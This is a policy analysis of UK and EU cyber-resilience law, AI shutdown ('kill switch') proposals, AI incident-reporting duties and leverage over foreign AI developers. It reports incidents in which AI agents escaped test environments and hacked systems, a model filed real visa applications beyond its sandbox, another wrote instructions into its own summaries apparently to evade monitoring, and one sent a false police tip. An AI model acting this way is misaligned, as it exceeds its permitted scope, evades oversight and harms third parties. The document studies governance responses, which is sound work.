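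There is a good case for some secrecy, because the full text might tell an attacker which product a power station uses and what is wrong with it. But MPs could not judge from an annual count whether ministers had dealt with a dangerous agent or punished a company they disliked. An amendment on foreign cyber threats, which MPs debated in June, offered a better model. It would have given Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee any material too sensitive to publish.

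### A power to shut down data centres and AI systems

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power designed for AI emergencies. According to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent had signed the amendment by 3 June. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it.

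Sobel's new clause 12, which is separate from the Bill's own clause 12 on critical suppliers, would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or the AI systems "used or deployed" by them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- one or more relevant network and information systems had suffered a compromise
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused it or contributed to it
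- the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A regional blackout would have met the test whether a criminal used a model to cause it or the model acted on its own.

Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and prevent a recurrence before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime.

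The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or turned systems off to enforce the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to intervene and award compensation. The clause gave no such right against the order itself, so the operator would have had to challenge it through ordinary judicial review.

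The drafting also left a serious gap, because a system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. If an unreleased model had escaped during testing in a British data centre and attacked the electricity grid, the minister could not have met the emergency test.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June but did not add it to the Bill. In August Lord Clement-Jones tabled a new version, which Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding later supported. The new version closed the gap by covering AI systems "operating from data centres", whether or not anyone had released them. It also proposed duties for companies that deployed AI on a substantial scale, with prison sentences of up to two years for failing to comply.

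Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute set standards for the most advanced AI systems and order a company to suspend a system that failed to meet them. The Institute could have ordered a suspension only if the AI system's capabilities posed a material risk to the systems that essential activities rely on. It could have acted before an emergency, when stopping a model would do the least damage to its users.

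Peers called the shutdown power a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected it on 11 September. It said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government also argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (BBC report reproduced in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

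Parliament has not dropped the idea. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

### Would a shutdown work?

An order to close a whole data centre would affect customers who had nothing to do with the emergency. If a colocation site housed both an AI developer and a company storing X-rays, closing it to stop the developer's model would also make hospitals lose access to their images. Supporters can reply that both versions also let the minister stop an AI system without closing the data centre. An operator could often cut power to one tenant's hall and leave the others running, especially if it had practised. Some of the largest AI sites have only one customer, so closing them would not affect other tenants.

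This reply is convincing for a model in training but less so for one in everyday use, because every hospital and bank relying on the model would lose it at once, however precisely the operator cut the power. Neither version of the clause expressly required the minister to weigh that harm. Part 4 directions must be necessary and proportionate, and a shutdown power should be subject to at least the same condition.

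The government is right that a model can often run elsewhere. Anyone can run an open-weight model abroad, and an agent attacking a British water company may be running on a server in Virginia. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the same objection about systems built in the United States. Cloud providers also design their services to move work automatically when a building fails, a kind of resilience the Bill encourages, so closing a site near London might just move the model to Dublin.

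A shutdown would sometimes fail, but if an attack came from machines in Surrey, switching them off could stop it or at least give the victims time to disconnect. An order to the developer could do more than an order to the data centre's operator, because a developer can halt the copies of its AI system that it runs in every country. The Lords version is therefore the better design because it places duties on AI companies, although a company with no staff or assets in Britain might ignore the order.

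In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported a different criticism, that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. In June MPs had rejected a proposed strategy on that dependence by 255 votes to 77, according to a summary by the MP Valerie Vaz. Dependence also affects shutdown decisions, because ministers would have less reason to hesitate before shutting down a model if, for example, a hospital using it had a second system ready.

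### What EU law would allow

NIS2 contains no general power to shut down AI systems, but Article 5 lets member states adopt measures that provide a higher level of cyber security, as long as they are consistent with other EU law. Germany, for instance, could make near-miss reports compulsory or add AI developers to the companies covered by its own law. Regulating how models behave would risk a conflict with the AI Act, which already sets EU-wide rules for them. Stricter German rules would also not normally bind a cloud provider that makes its security decisions in Dublin, because Ireland has jurisdiction over it.

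The European Commission can change the thresholds for significant incidents without a new directive, by amending its implementing regulation with a committee of national representatives. It could, for example, count an incident as significant when an AI agent alters customers' data without the provider's permission, even if the loss is below €500,000. This change would apply directly across the EU. But the Commission can decide only which incidents are significant. It cannot make a company report an event that left data and services unharmed, and it cannot add AI developers to the list of sectors.

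Article 32 comes closest to a power to shut systems down. It lets a national authority give an essential provider binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, and order it to stop conduct that breaks the directive. If a cloud provider let a badly controlled AI agent manage its customers' accounts, the authority could order the provider to withdraw the agent's access.

If the provider still failed to comply, the authority could seek to suspend a certification or authorisation for the service. This would have little effect on a data centre that needed neither to operate. The authority also could not use Article 32 against a model just for being dangerous if the provider had met all its security duties.

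### Which powers best fit the law's purpose?

The Bill and NIS2 are meant to protect the security of network and information systems. Westminster Brief records that in July ministers told peers the Bill had broader aims, including national security and a stronger economy. Those aims could justify almost any rule about AI, so the narrower purpose is a better test. The table starts with the powers that fit that purpose best.

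| Power | Who decides | How far it stretches the law's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Orders under NIS2 Article 32 | National authority | Not at all, because they enforce existing security duties |
| Designating a critical supplier | The customer's regulator | Very little, because an essential service relies on the supplier's systems |
| Changing EU incident thresholds | European Commission, with member states | Little, because data or a service must still suffer harm |
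| Part 4 directions | Secretary of State | Somewhat, because the aim is national security, though the risk must involve a system |
| Adding AI products to digital services | Parliament | Somewhat, because the duties are familiar but would cover many trivial products |
| Clause 29 regulations, or stricter national rules under NIS2 Article 5 | UK ministers, or a member state | Little for AI failures in hospitals, a lot for AI training |
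| Shutting down data centres or AI systems | Secretary of State | A lot, because the other duties are meant to keep services running |
| "Red lines" for AI products | AI Security Institute | Most, because approval depends on what a model can do |

The shutdown power is the hardest to fit into cyber-resilience law. Its emergency test suits these laws, because it requires a compromised system and they are meant to prevent compromises. But data-centre operators would have to build sites that keep running through almost any failure and also shut down when a minister orders it. Engineers can meet both requirements, for example by giving each tenant a separate power supply, but the law would have to say which takes priority in an emergency. Parliament could settle that more carefully in a separate Act than in a late amendment to a cyber-security bill.

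## Would a reporting duty on AI developers work better?

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model did, whereas a colocation operator sees little beyond its tenants' electricity use. The EU, California and New York have therefore passed laws that require developers to report incidents. These laws cover some incidents that cyber law does not, but most of their duties apply only after serious harm. Britain has already had problems with a reporting law that set its threshold too high.

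### The record of cyber reporting

The government has reviewed the 2018 Regulations twice. The first review, DCMS's *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020), found that the reporting thresholds needed to change. The thresholds for digital services such as cloud computing were based on the population of the whole EU, so a failure could affect many people in Britain without having to be reported. Ministers lowered those thresholds in 2021.

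In 2022 the UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* found that regulators were still receiving almost no reports. The reporting thresholds remained too high, and the law covered only incidents that disrupted a service. The review concluded that the Regulations were "not effective at capturing the right cyber incidents".

It also found that some organisations might not be reporting incidents for fear of fines, although no regulator had ever issued one. Seven of the 13 digital providers that answered the question said it was not easy to tell whether the Regulations covered them. The sample is very small, but an AI developer would have the same difficulty working out whether its hosted model is a cloud service.

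In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) give the most detailed figures since then. They sent freedom of information requests to each regulator and counted 103 reports for 2024, compared with the 13 that the government recorded for 2019. Only 30 of the 103 concerned cyber security.

About two-thirds of the reports came from Scotland's health boards and the Northern Ireland government, although Scotland and Northern Ireland have only about a ninth of the UK's population. The energy sector in Great Britain reported nothing. In England, the Department of Health and Social Care received 54 reports but decided that only six met its thresholds, which include putting more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. The differences probably have more to do with how each regulator sets and applies its thresholds than with how often computers fail.

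Ali and Hicks compared the 30 cyber reports with 89 serious incidents that the National Cyber Security Centre handled in the year to August 2024. They estimated that about two-thirds of such incidents might not be reported under the Regulations. The estimate is rough, because the centre also helps organisations outside the regulated sectors and grades severity by its own criteria.

Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025) cites 1,276 incidents reported across Europe in 2024, up 18% in a year. That is roughly twice Britain's rate per person, but the EU count includes banks, which the UK Regulations leave out. System failures caused 51% of the EU incidents and malicious actions 37%, according to figures quoted by Ali and Hicks. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) counts 188 incidents in telecoms, which had separate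 reporting rules until October 2024. Nearly all these figures predate NIS2, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

None of these numbers measures how many incidents happened. If reports rise after the Bill takes effect, the cause could be better reporting, more attacks or both. The figures also don't separate incidents that involved AI from those that didn't. The health department knew that five of its six incidents were ransomware attacks, but it had no data on something as basic as how the attackers got in. A regulator that counted AI incidents without asking what the model did would know just as little about how they happened.

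### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Critical infrastructure" has the same meaning as in the CER Directive, so it can include a data centre that an essential service needs. The disruption must be "irreversible", which is a high threshold. If an AI system blacked out a city and engineers restored the power by morning, its developer could argue that the disruption was reversible. A regulator might reply that the consequences were permanent, particularly if someone had died, but a death would already be covered by the first item on the list.

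Article 73 of the Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. High-risk systems include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of electricity and water supplies. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The supplier must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A data-centre operator using a high-risk system must tell the supplier immediately if it identifies a serious incident.

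Article 73 will have little effect for some time, because EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The new date for this group of systems is December 2027.

Article 55 matters more for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the cyber security of the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer renting a data hall would therefore have a duty under the AI Act to protect its model's weights from theft, even if NIS2 did not cover the developer.

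The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cyber-security breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere
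- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with Article 55. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Meta refused, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

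The five-day deadline for reporting cyber-security breaches is the Code's most useful addition, because the Act's own definition does not mention such breaches. It is also the most open to challenge, since a code cannot widen the law. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it had no duty to report a break-in that caused none of the four listed harms.

Developers' duties under Article 55 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

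Its first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover those tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that this includes any test connected to the live internet. The companies could reply that the phrase means planned trials, whereas they had meant to keep their models in a simulation. The wording favours the companies, but their argument would not apply to any model that was already on sale in the EU when it broke in. If they won, the AI Act's reporting duty would not cover most of the incidents that prompted the investigations.

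### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

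- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth category is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so developers can test for deception without having to report every case they find.

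New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Congress may add a federal duty or replace the state ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed FRONTIER Act, says the Act would require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill, and create a public register of frontier developers. A narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

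The federal government has published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If an outsider manipulated the agent, the guidance does not treat the event as primarily a control incident.

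### The duties compared

The UK row follows the Bill as introduced.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bill | Regulated organisations, including data-centre operators | Significant actual or likely impact; for data centres, also impact an incident "could have had" | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre |
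| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage, actual or possible | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National authority or response team |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident; under the Code, also a serious cyber breach | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | AI Office |
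| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York Department of Financial Services |

The AI laws allow more time for reporting than the cyber laws. This is reasonable because a developer may need days to find out whether its model caused an outage at another company, while a shift manager can confirm within minutes that a hall has lost power. But other potential victims may need a warning sooner. A short first notice within 24 hours, followed by a fuller report, would suit both kinds of incident.

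### Would the AI laws catch more?

The difference is clearest when someone steals a private model's weights. The Bill would often not cover such a theft, but the Code gives the developer five days to report it. California requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which may happen as much as a year later.

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would be a serious cyber-security breach under the Code, unless the exemption for testing applied. OpenAI disclosed it well before the deadline, but Google would have had to report its three break-ins in early August. SB 53 would probably not have required either company to report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

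SB 53 comes closest to covering deception. Its fourth category might apply to the OpenAI model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, if the model was trying to escape monitoring and no test had been designed to provoke this. OpenAI could still argue that the summaries did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and outsiders who never see the summaries cannot question it.

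Some incidents fall outside all the laws in the table. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. This was a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model had left the environment it was told to work in, but it caused no harm that would trigger the duties in the table.

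The hospital's booking agent is a harder case even for the federal guidance. The agent did only what its account permitted, and if the hospital had set no other limits, there was no control for it to compromise. The AI Act might help if a patient was seriously harmed and the agent ran on one of the largest models. The model's developer would then have to report the incident, but it would first need to hear about it, and the hospital has little reason to tell a company it may have no contract with.

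A duty on developers would therefore work better for tests and stolen models than for harm that occurs when someone other than the developer is using the model. For tests and stolen models, what the model did should trigger the duty to report, as it does in the federal guidance. A law that required reports only after death or irreversible disruption would repeat the mistake that the 2022 review found in the UK Regulations.

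### Proposals in Britain

The idea of a British AI incident system predates the Bill. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called the lack of one a "concerning gap" in the UK's regulatory plans and addressed its recommendations to DSIT. It noted that aviation and medicine already collect and investigate incidents, and that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* says the centre later proposed that a UK AI bill should require companies to report serious incidents and give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from them.

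In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed a legal duty aimed at threats such as loss of control and cyber attacks on infrastructure. Ortega based the case on sectors such as nuclear power and aviation, where governments already treat safety failures as a national security matter. But the proposal covers incidents after a model is deployed, and most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. The duty would have to start earlier to cover them.

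Iqbal Mohamed's amendments followed a plan by PauseAI UK (2026) and would have sent technical details of AI incidents to the AI Security Institute. The group argued that because the Bill classifies incidents by their effects, officials could miss that incidents in two sectors came from the same underlying failure. Regulators would also keep a shared register of known failures. A hospital could check the register, which partly answers the objection that it cannot tell whether a failure is new.

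On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, who had proposed the shutdown power in June, wanted a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its own inquiry in October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of four AI companies. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it would compare the Bill's proposed protections with the evidence, including on how companies report incidents.

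The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps and calls on the government to close it. The committee points out that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary co-operation, which does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It suggests that the UK may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm as well as targeted rules. It also wants a government strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This matters for incident reporting because the AI-agent clause and a separate AI law could easily require reports of the same event.

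The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, which would make its reply due by 18 January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has already given a general answer. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair published a transcript of their exchange on 30 November. Burnham called that day the start of "a new conversation about AI" and quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised his position as the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. A reporting duty would be one way for ministers to find out when a company had failed to keep that control.

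### Extend cyber law, write an AI law, or link the two?

Extending cyber law would be quickest, because the regulators, deadlines and penalties already exist. Its duties also cover the hospitals and water companies that would suffer the harm. But the thresholds fit AI badly. A digital service must currently report an outage of more than 750,000 user-hours, according to Ali and Hicks. If a chatbot counted as a cloud service and had 10 million UK users online, an outage would reach that threshold in under five minutes. Yet the developer would not have to report that its model had broken into a furniture manufacturer.

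An AI law could set thresholds that suit AI. It could also cover developers whether or not they own data centres or sell cloud computing, which would end the odd result that the same escape is reportable from a building the developer owns but not from one it rents. But an AI law would take longer to pass, and a duty on developers cannot do much about open-weight models running on other people's computers.

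Linking the two sets of duties would keep both and ensure that the bodies receiving the reports share them. Suppose a model under test publishes a malicious software package that disrupts a British water company. The company discovers the disruption on Monday and reports it to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre by Tuesday, naming the package. On Wednesday the model's developer finds the package in its test records and reports it to the AI Security Institute. If the Centre and the Institute share reports, they can match the package name that day, then tell the water company that the package came from an AI model and tell the developer that its test did real damage.

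Without the link, the water company might spend weeks looking for a criminal gang. The developer's report would also help any other company that had installed the package without noticing. The best argument for requiring both reports is that neither would explain the incident alone.

The government could start on this before it writes an AI law. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) describes an open-ended item in the Bill's full notification. Guidance could ask organisations to use that item to say whether an AI system was involved, which one and what it did. Some organisations would leave it blank, but officials could use the answers to make a first estimate of how common these incidents are.

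### Duplicate reports

It can be useful for two companies to report the same incident, as with the water company and the developer, but making one company report the same facts twice mostly wastes time. For example, a large cloud provider that develops AI could have to report one stolen database to a cyber regulator, a data protection regulator and an AI authority, each with its own form and deadline.

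The EU has begun to deal with this. On 26 May 2026, member states, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for NIS2 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting* (2026). Article 73 of the AI Act also limits AI reports to breaches of fundamental rights for some suppliers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. The single entry point in the Digital Omnibus would go further if lawmakers approve it.

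Britain could do the same with one online form that sends each authority the parts it needs. The form would need agreed terms. Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting* describes a common framework with 29 criteria, which is probably too many for a first notice but reasonable for a final report. A shared reference number would let officials connect reports from different companies without the companies having to share confidential information with each other.

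### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Reports of these near misses are particularly valuable for AI because developers can update a model or its controls before the same failure hurts anyone. The American guidance also calls for reports of near misses, and defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

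Reporting every attempt that a filter blocks would be difficult because there would be so many, as with failures of spare equipment at data centres. Agents run millions of tasks, and many will try something that gets blocked.

A workable rule could require developers to send monthly totals of blocked attempts by type, and to report an event individually if only luck or the last remaining safeguard had prevented harm. The totals would include an agent's attempt to reach the internet that was blocked by a firewall, but the developer would have to report the event individually if the agent got through and stopped because its task had ended. Developers would have to make some difficult judgements about cases in between, as data-centre operators will under the Bill.

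Voluntary reporting alone is unlikely to be enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/151* (2018), which the UK inherited, already encourages digital providers to report incidents with previously unknown features. The Information Commissioner received 11 reports of any kind from digital providers in 2024, and only five met the threshold. AI companies also have a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends compulsory reports for defined incidents and a voluntary channel for everything else.

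### Protecting those who report

A candid report may set out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police publicly criticised the delay, and a company with worse intentions might conclude that it is safer not to report.

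Supporters of compulsory reporting think a shared system would encourage companies to share information instead of hiding incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one who makes this argument. It is more plausible if every company has to report, because reporting then doesn't make any one company look worse than the others.

The law should protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes. For instance, a court could refuse to accept the report as evidence, while a claimant could still obtain the original logs. Under NIS2, reporting already does not in itself increase liability. British experience suggests that this protection needs to be well publicised, since organisations feared fines for reporting even when regulators had issued none. Employees also need protection, because they may be the only people who know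 that a developer has failed to report. SB 53 protects some of them against retaliation, and the Commons committee lists whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified.

Too much confidentiality can make incidents hard to study. Ali and Hicks had to make 22 information requests because the National Cyber Security Centre, as part of GCHQ, is exempt from freedom of information law. The Bill would require regulators to send the centre an annual summary of incidents, but researchers might not see it. California's law is better on this point because it exempts individual reports from public disclosure but requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

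### Who could judge a model's behaviour?

A cyber regulator can work out whether a hospital lost access to its records, but it would find it much harder to decide whether an AI agent cancelled appointments because of a fluke, a badly written instruction or a fault in the model that will recur elsewhere. In the 2022 review, five regulators said they lacked the right tools to implement even the existing Regulations. Some regulators struggled to recruit people who understood both cyber security and their own sector. Needing staff who also understand AI would stretch all twelve regulators.

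The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but the Commons committee stresses that it is not a regulator. Giving it the power to punish developers could also damage the relationships that give it early access to models. It would be sensible for the institute to analyse developers' reports and advise on them, except when an incident occurred in its own tests, and for a separate authority to enforce the duty to report. Sector regulators would still handle the effects on hospitals or water supplies.

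The institute would need the authority's power to demand logs, because it could not check the explanation using only a developer's summary of its model's behaviour. It would also need enough staff to rerun important incidents, particularly when a developer says a failure was a one-off.

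## Would these duties give a host country leverage over foreign AI companies?

Regulating the data centres on its territory might give a government information about incidents, influence over security at the sites, and the ability to make a foreign AI developer change its conduct. The Bill would give Britain considerable influence over site security and some useful information. It would give ministers much less power over how developers behave, because a developer can train, test and sell a model without owning anything in Britain.

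### Which foreign companies come within the Bill

The Bill's duties apply to companies that provide a regulated service in the UK, wherever they are established. They would cover an American company that runs a large enough data centre in Slough, and could cover an American cloud provider with British customers, even if its machines are in Virginia. A foreign operator would have to nominate a UK representative, which would give the regulator somebody to contact.

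For a foreign AI developer, the result depends on how it does business in Britain.

| What the developer does | Its duties under the Bill | What British authorities could act against |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a UK data centre of at least 10 megawatts | Those of a data-centre operator | The building, the equipment and UK bank accounts |
| Rents a UK data hall to train models | None for the training | Nothing under the Bill, though the landlord has its own duties |
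| Sells cloud computing to UK customers from abroad | Those of a cloud provider | Any assets it has in the UK |
| Offers a chatbot to UK users from abroad | Only if the chatbot counts as a cloud service or search engine | Any assets it has in the UK |

### Could Britain make a foreign company pay?

Suppose a hyperscale cloud company has a worldwide turnover of £200 billion, and a colocation firm with one British building has a turnover of £20 million. Each commits a serious breach, for which the maximum fine is the higher of £17 million or 4% of turnover.

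| | Hyperscale cloud company | Small colocation firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | £200 billion | £20 million |
| 4% of turnover | £8 billion | £800,000 |
| Maximum fine | £8 billion | £17 million |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 4% | 85% |
| Equivalent in revenue | About 15 days | About 310 days |

The maximum fine would probably bankrupt the colocation firm. The cloud company could survive its £8 billion maximum, but a fine of that size would worry any board. Ofcom would have to show that a fine was proportionate, and a late incident report would not justify billions. The maximum also depends on whose turnover counts. If a UK subsidiary with a turnover of £2 billion ran the site, and a court counted only that subsidiary's turnover, the maximum would fall to £80 million.

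Ofcom would then have to collect the money. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, so a company with no British assets could ignore one, though this would make it difficult to do business in Britain. A company that owns a data centre in Britain could not ignore a fine so easily, because a British court can order its property seized.

The best argument that physical presence makes duties enforceable is that inspectors can visit a building and its owner cannot move it. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the June shutdown proposal, told MPs in the same debate that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them, for example by requiring them to meet cyber-security standards.

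Economists who study foreign investment describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which the host country gains bargaining power once the investor has spent its money. A company that had built a £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire would accept a lot of paperwork before abandoning it. But the government wants UK capacity to triple by 2030, and it hopes that some of the companies it might punish will build the next sites. Treating one investor harshly could deter the others.

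### Information about incidents

A foreign owner of a large UK data centre would have to tell Ofcom about serious outages, intrusions and near misses there. This would be a real gain, since operators can now refuse to answer officials' questions. But ministers would learn little about AI, because the reports would not have to mention it.

The government currently learns more about models through voluntary access. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours. The Bill would not have required OpenAI to report that result, because doing well in a properly contained test is not an incident.

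Britain could also pass incident data to other governments. In June the Conservative MP Iain Duncan Smith proposed an amendment to stop regulators sharing data with foreign authorities for prosecutions if the Secretary of State determined that their country could not guarantee a fair trial. The minister would have had to consider the views of experts and civil society groups, and report to Parliament every year.

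Duncan Smith feared that China would use ordinary-looking criminal complaints to obtain data identifying dissidents in Britain. He also warned that technical details of British networks could guide a state-sponsored attack. MPs rejected the amendment by 246 votes to 162, according to Valerie Vaz's summary of the debate.

Four months later the government proposed its own limit, the list of partners that Telecompaper reported: the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A fixed list is easier to apply than a judgement about each country's courts, and this one excludes China and the United Arab Emirates, the countries in two of Duncan Smith's main examples. It does not address unfair prosecutions in the listed countries.

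For AI incidents, it helps that the list includes the United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based. If a model escaped from a British data centre, officials could share what they knew with a government that has far more power over its developer. But the list leaves out Japan and South Korea, and an agent that had got into a British company's systems could easily be in Japanese or South Korean companies' systems too. The National Cyber Security Centre could still issue a public warning, but it would have to leave out anything too sensitive to publish.

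### Security at the site

Britain would gain the most leverage over how foreign companies run their data centres in the UK. Ofcom could inspect a foreign company's data centre, assess it against the code of practice and penalise the company for weak backup power or lax control over who enters. A developer that owned a UK site and kept a private model's weights there would have to secure the systems its data-centre service relied on, and the same locks and access controls would also make the weights harder to steal.

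NIS2's main-establishment rule can limit an EU country's authority over a data centre within its borders. If an American company with a site in Frankfurt made its European security decisions in Dublin, Ireland would supervise the site, and Germany could not fine the company under German NIS2 law.

Germany has one advantage that Britain lacks, because the European Commission can use the AI Act to restrict the sale of a model in all 27 member states, wherever the developer keeps its machines. That power comes from the size of the EU market, so Germany would benefit from it even if it hosted no data centres.

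Site rules also cannot stop another government from ordering a company's head office to hand over data stored in the building. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs in June that US law can compel American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over data they hold in Britain.

### Changing how a developer behaves

Suppose ministers wanted a foreign developer to stop testing a model's hacking abilities on machines connected to the internet. If the developer owned the UK data centre where it ran the tests, Ofcom could argue that the tests endangered the site's own systems and require better isolation. The developer could comply or move the tests to another country, which would be fairly cheap because tests need far fewer machines than training.

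Moving a large training run is harder, because the developer needs thousands of suitable chips somewhere else. But training does not have to happen near users, and a developer that rents its computing power can leave when the contract ends. Even a developer that owns its data centre could train one model in Britain and the next in Texas. The Bill would still apply to the British site, but the site would be used for other work.

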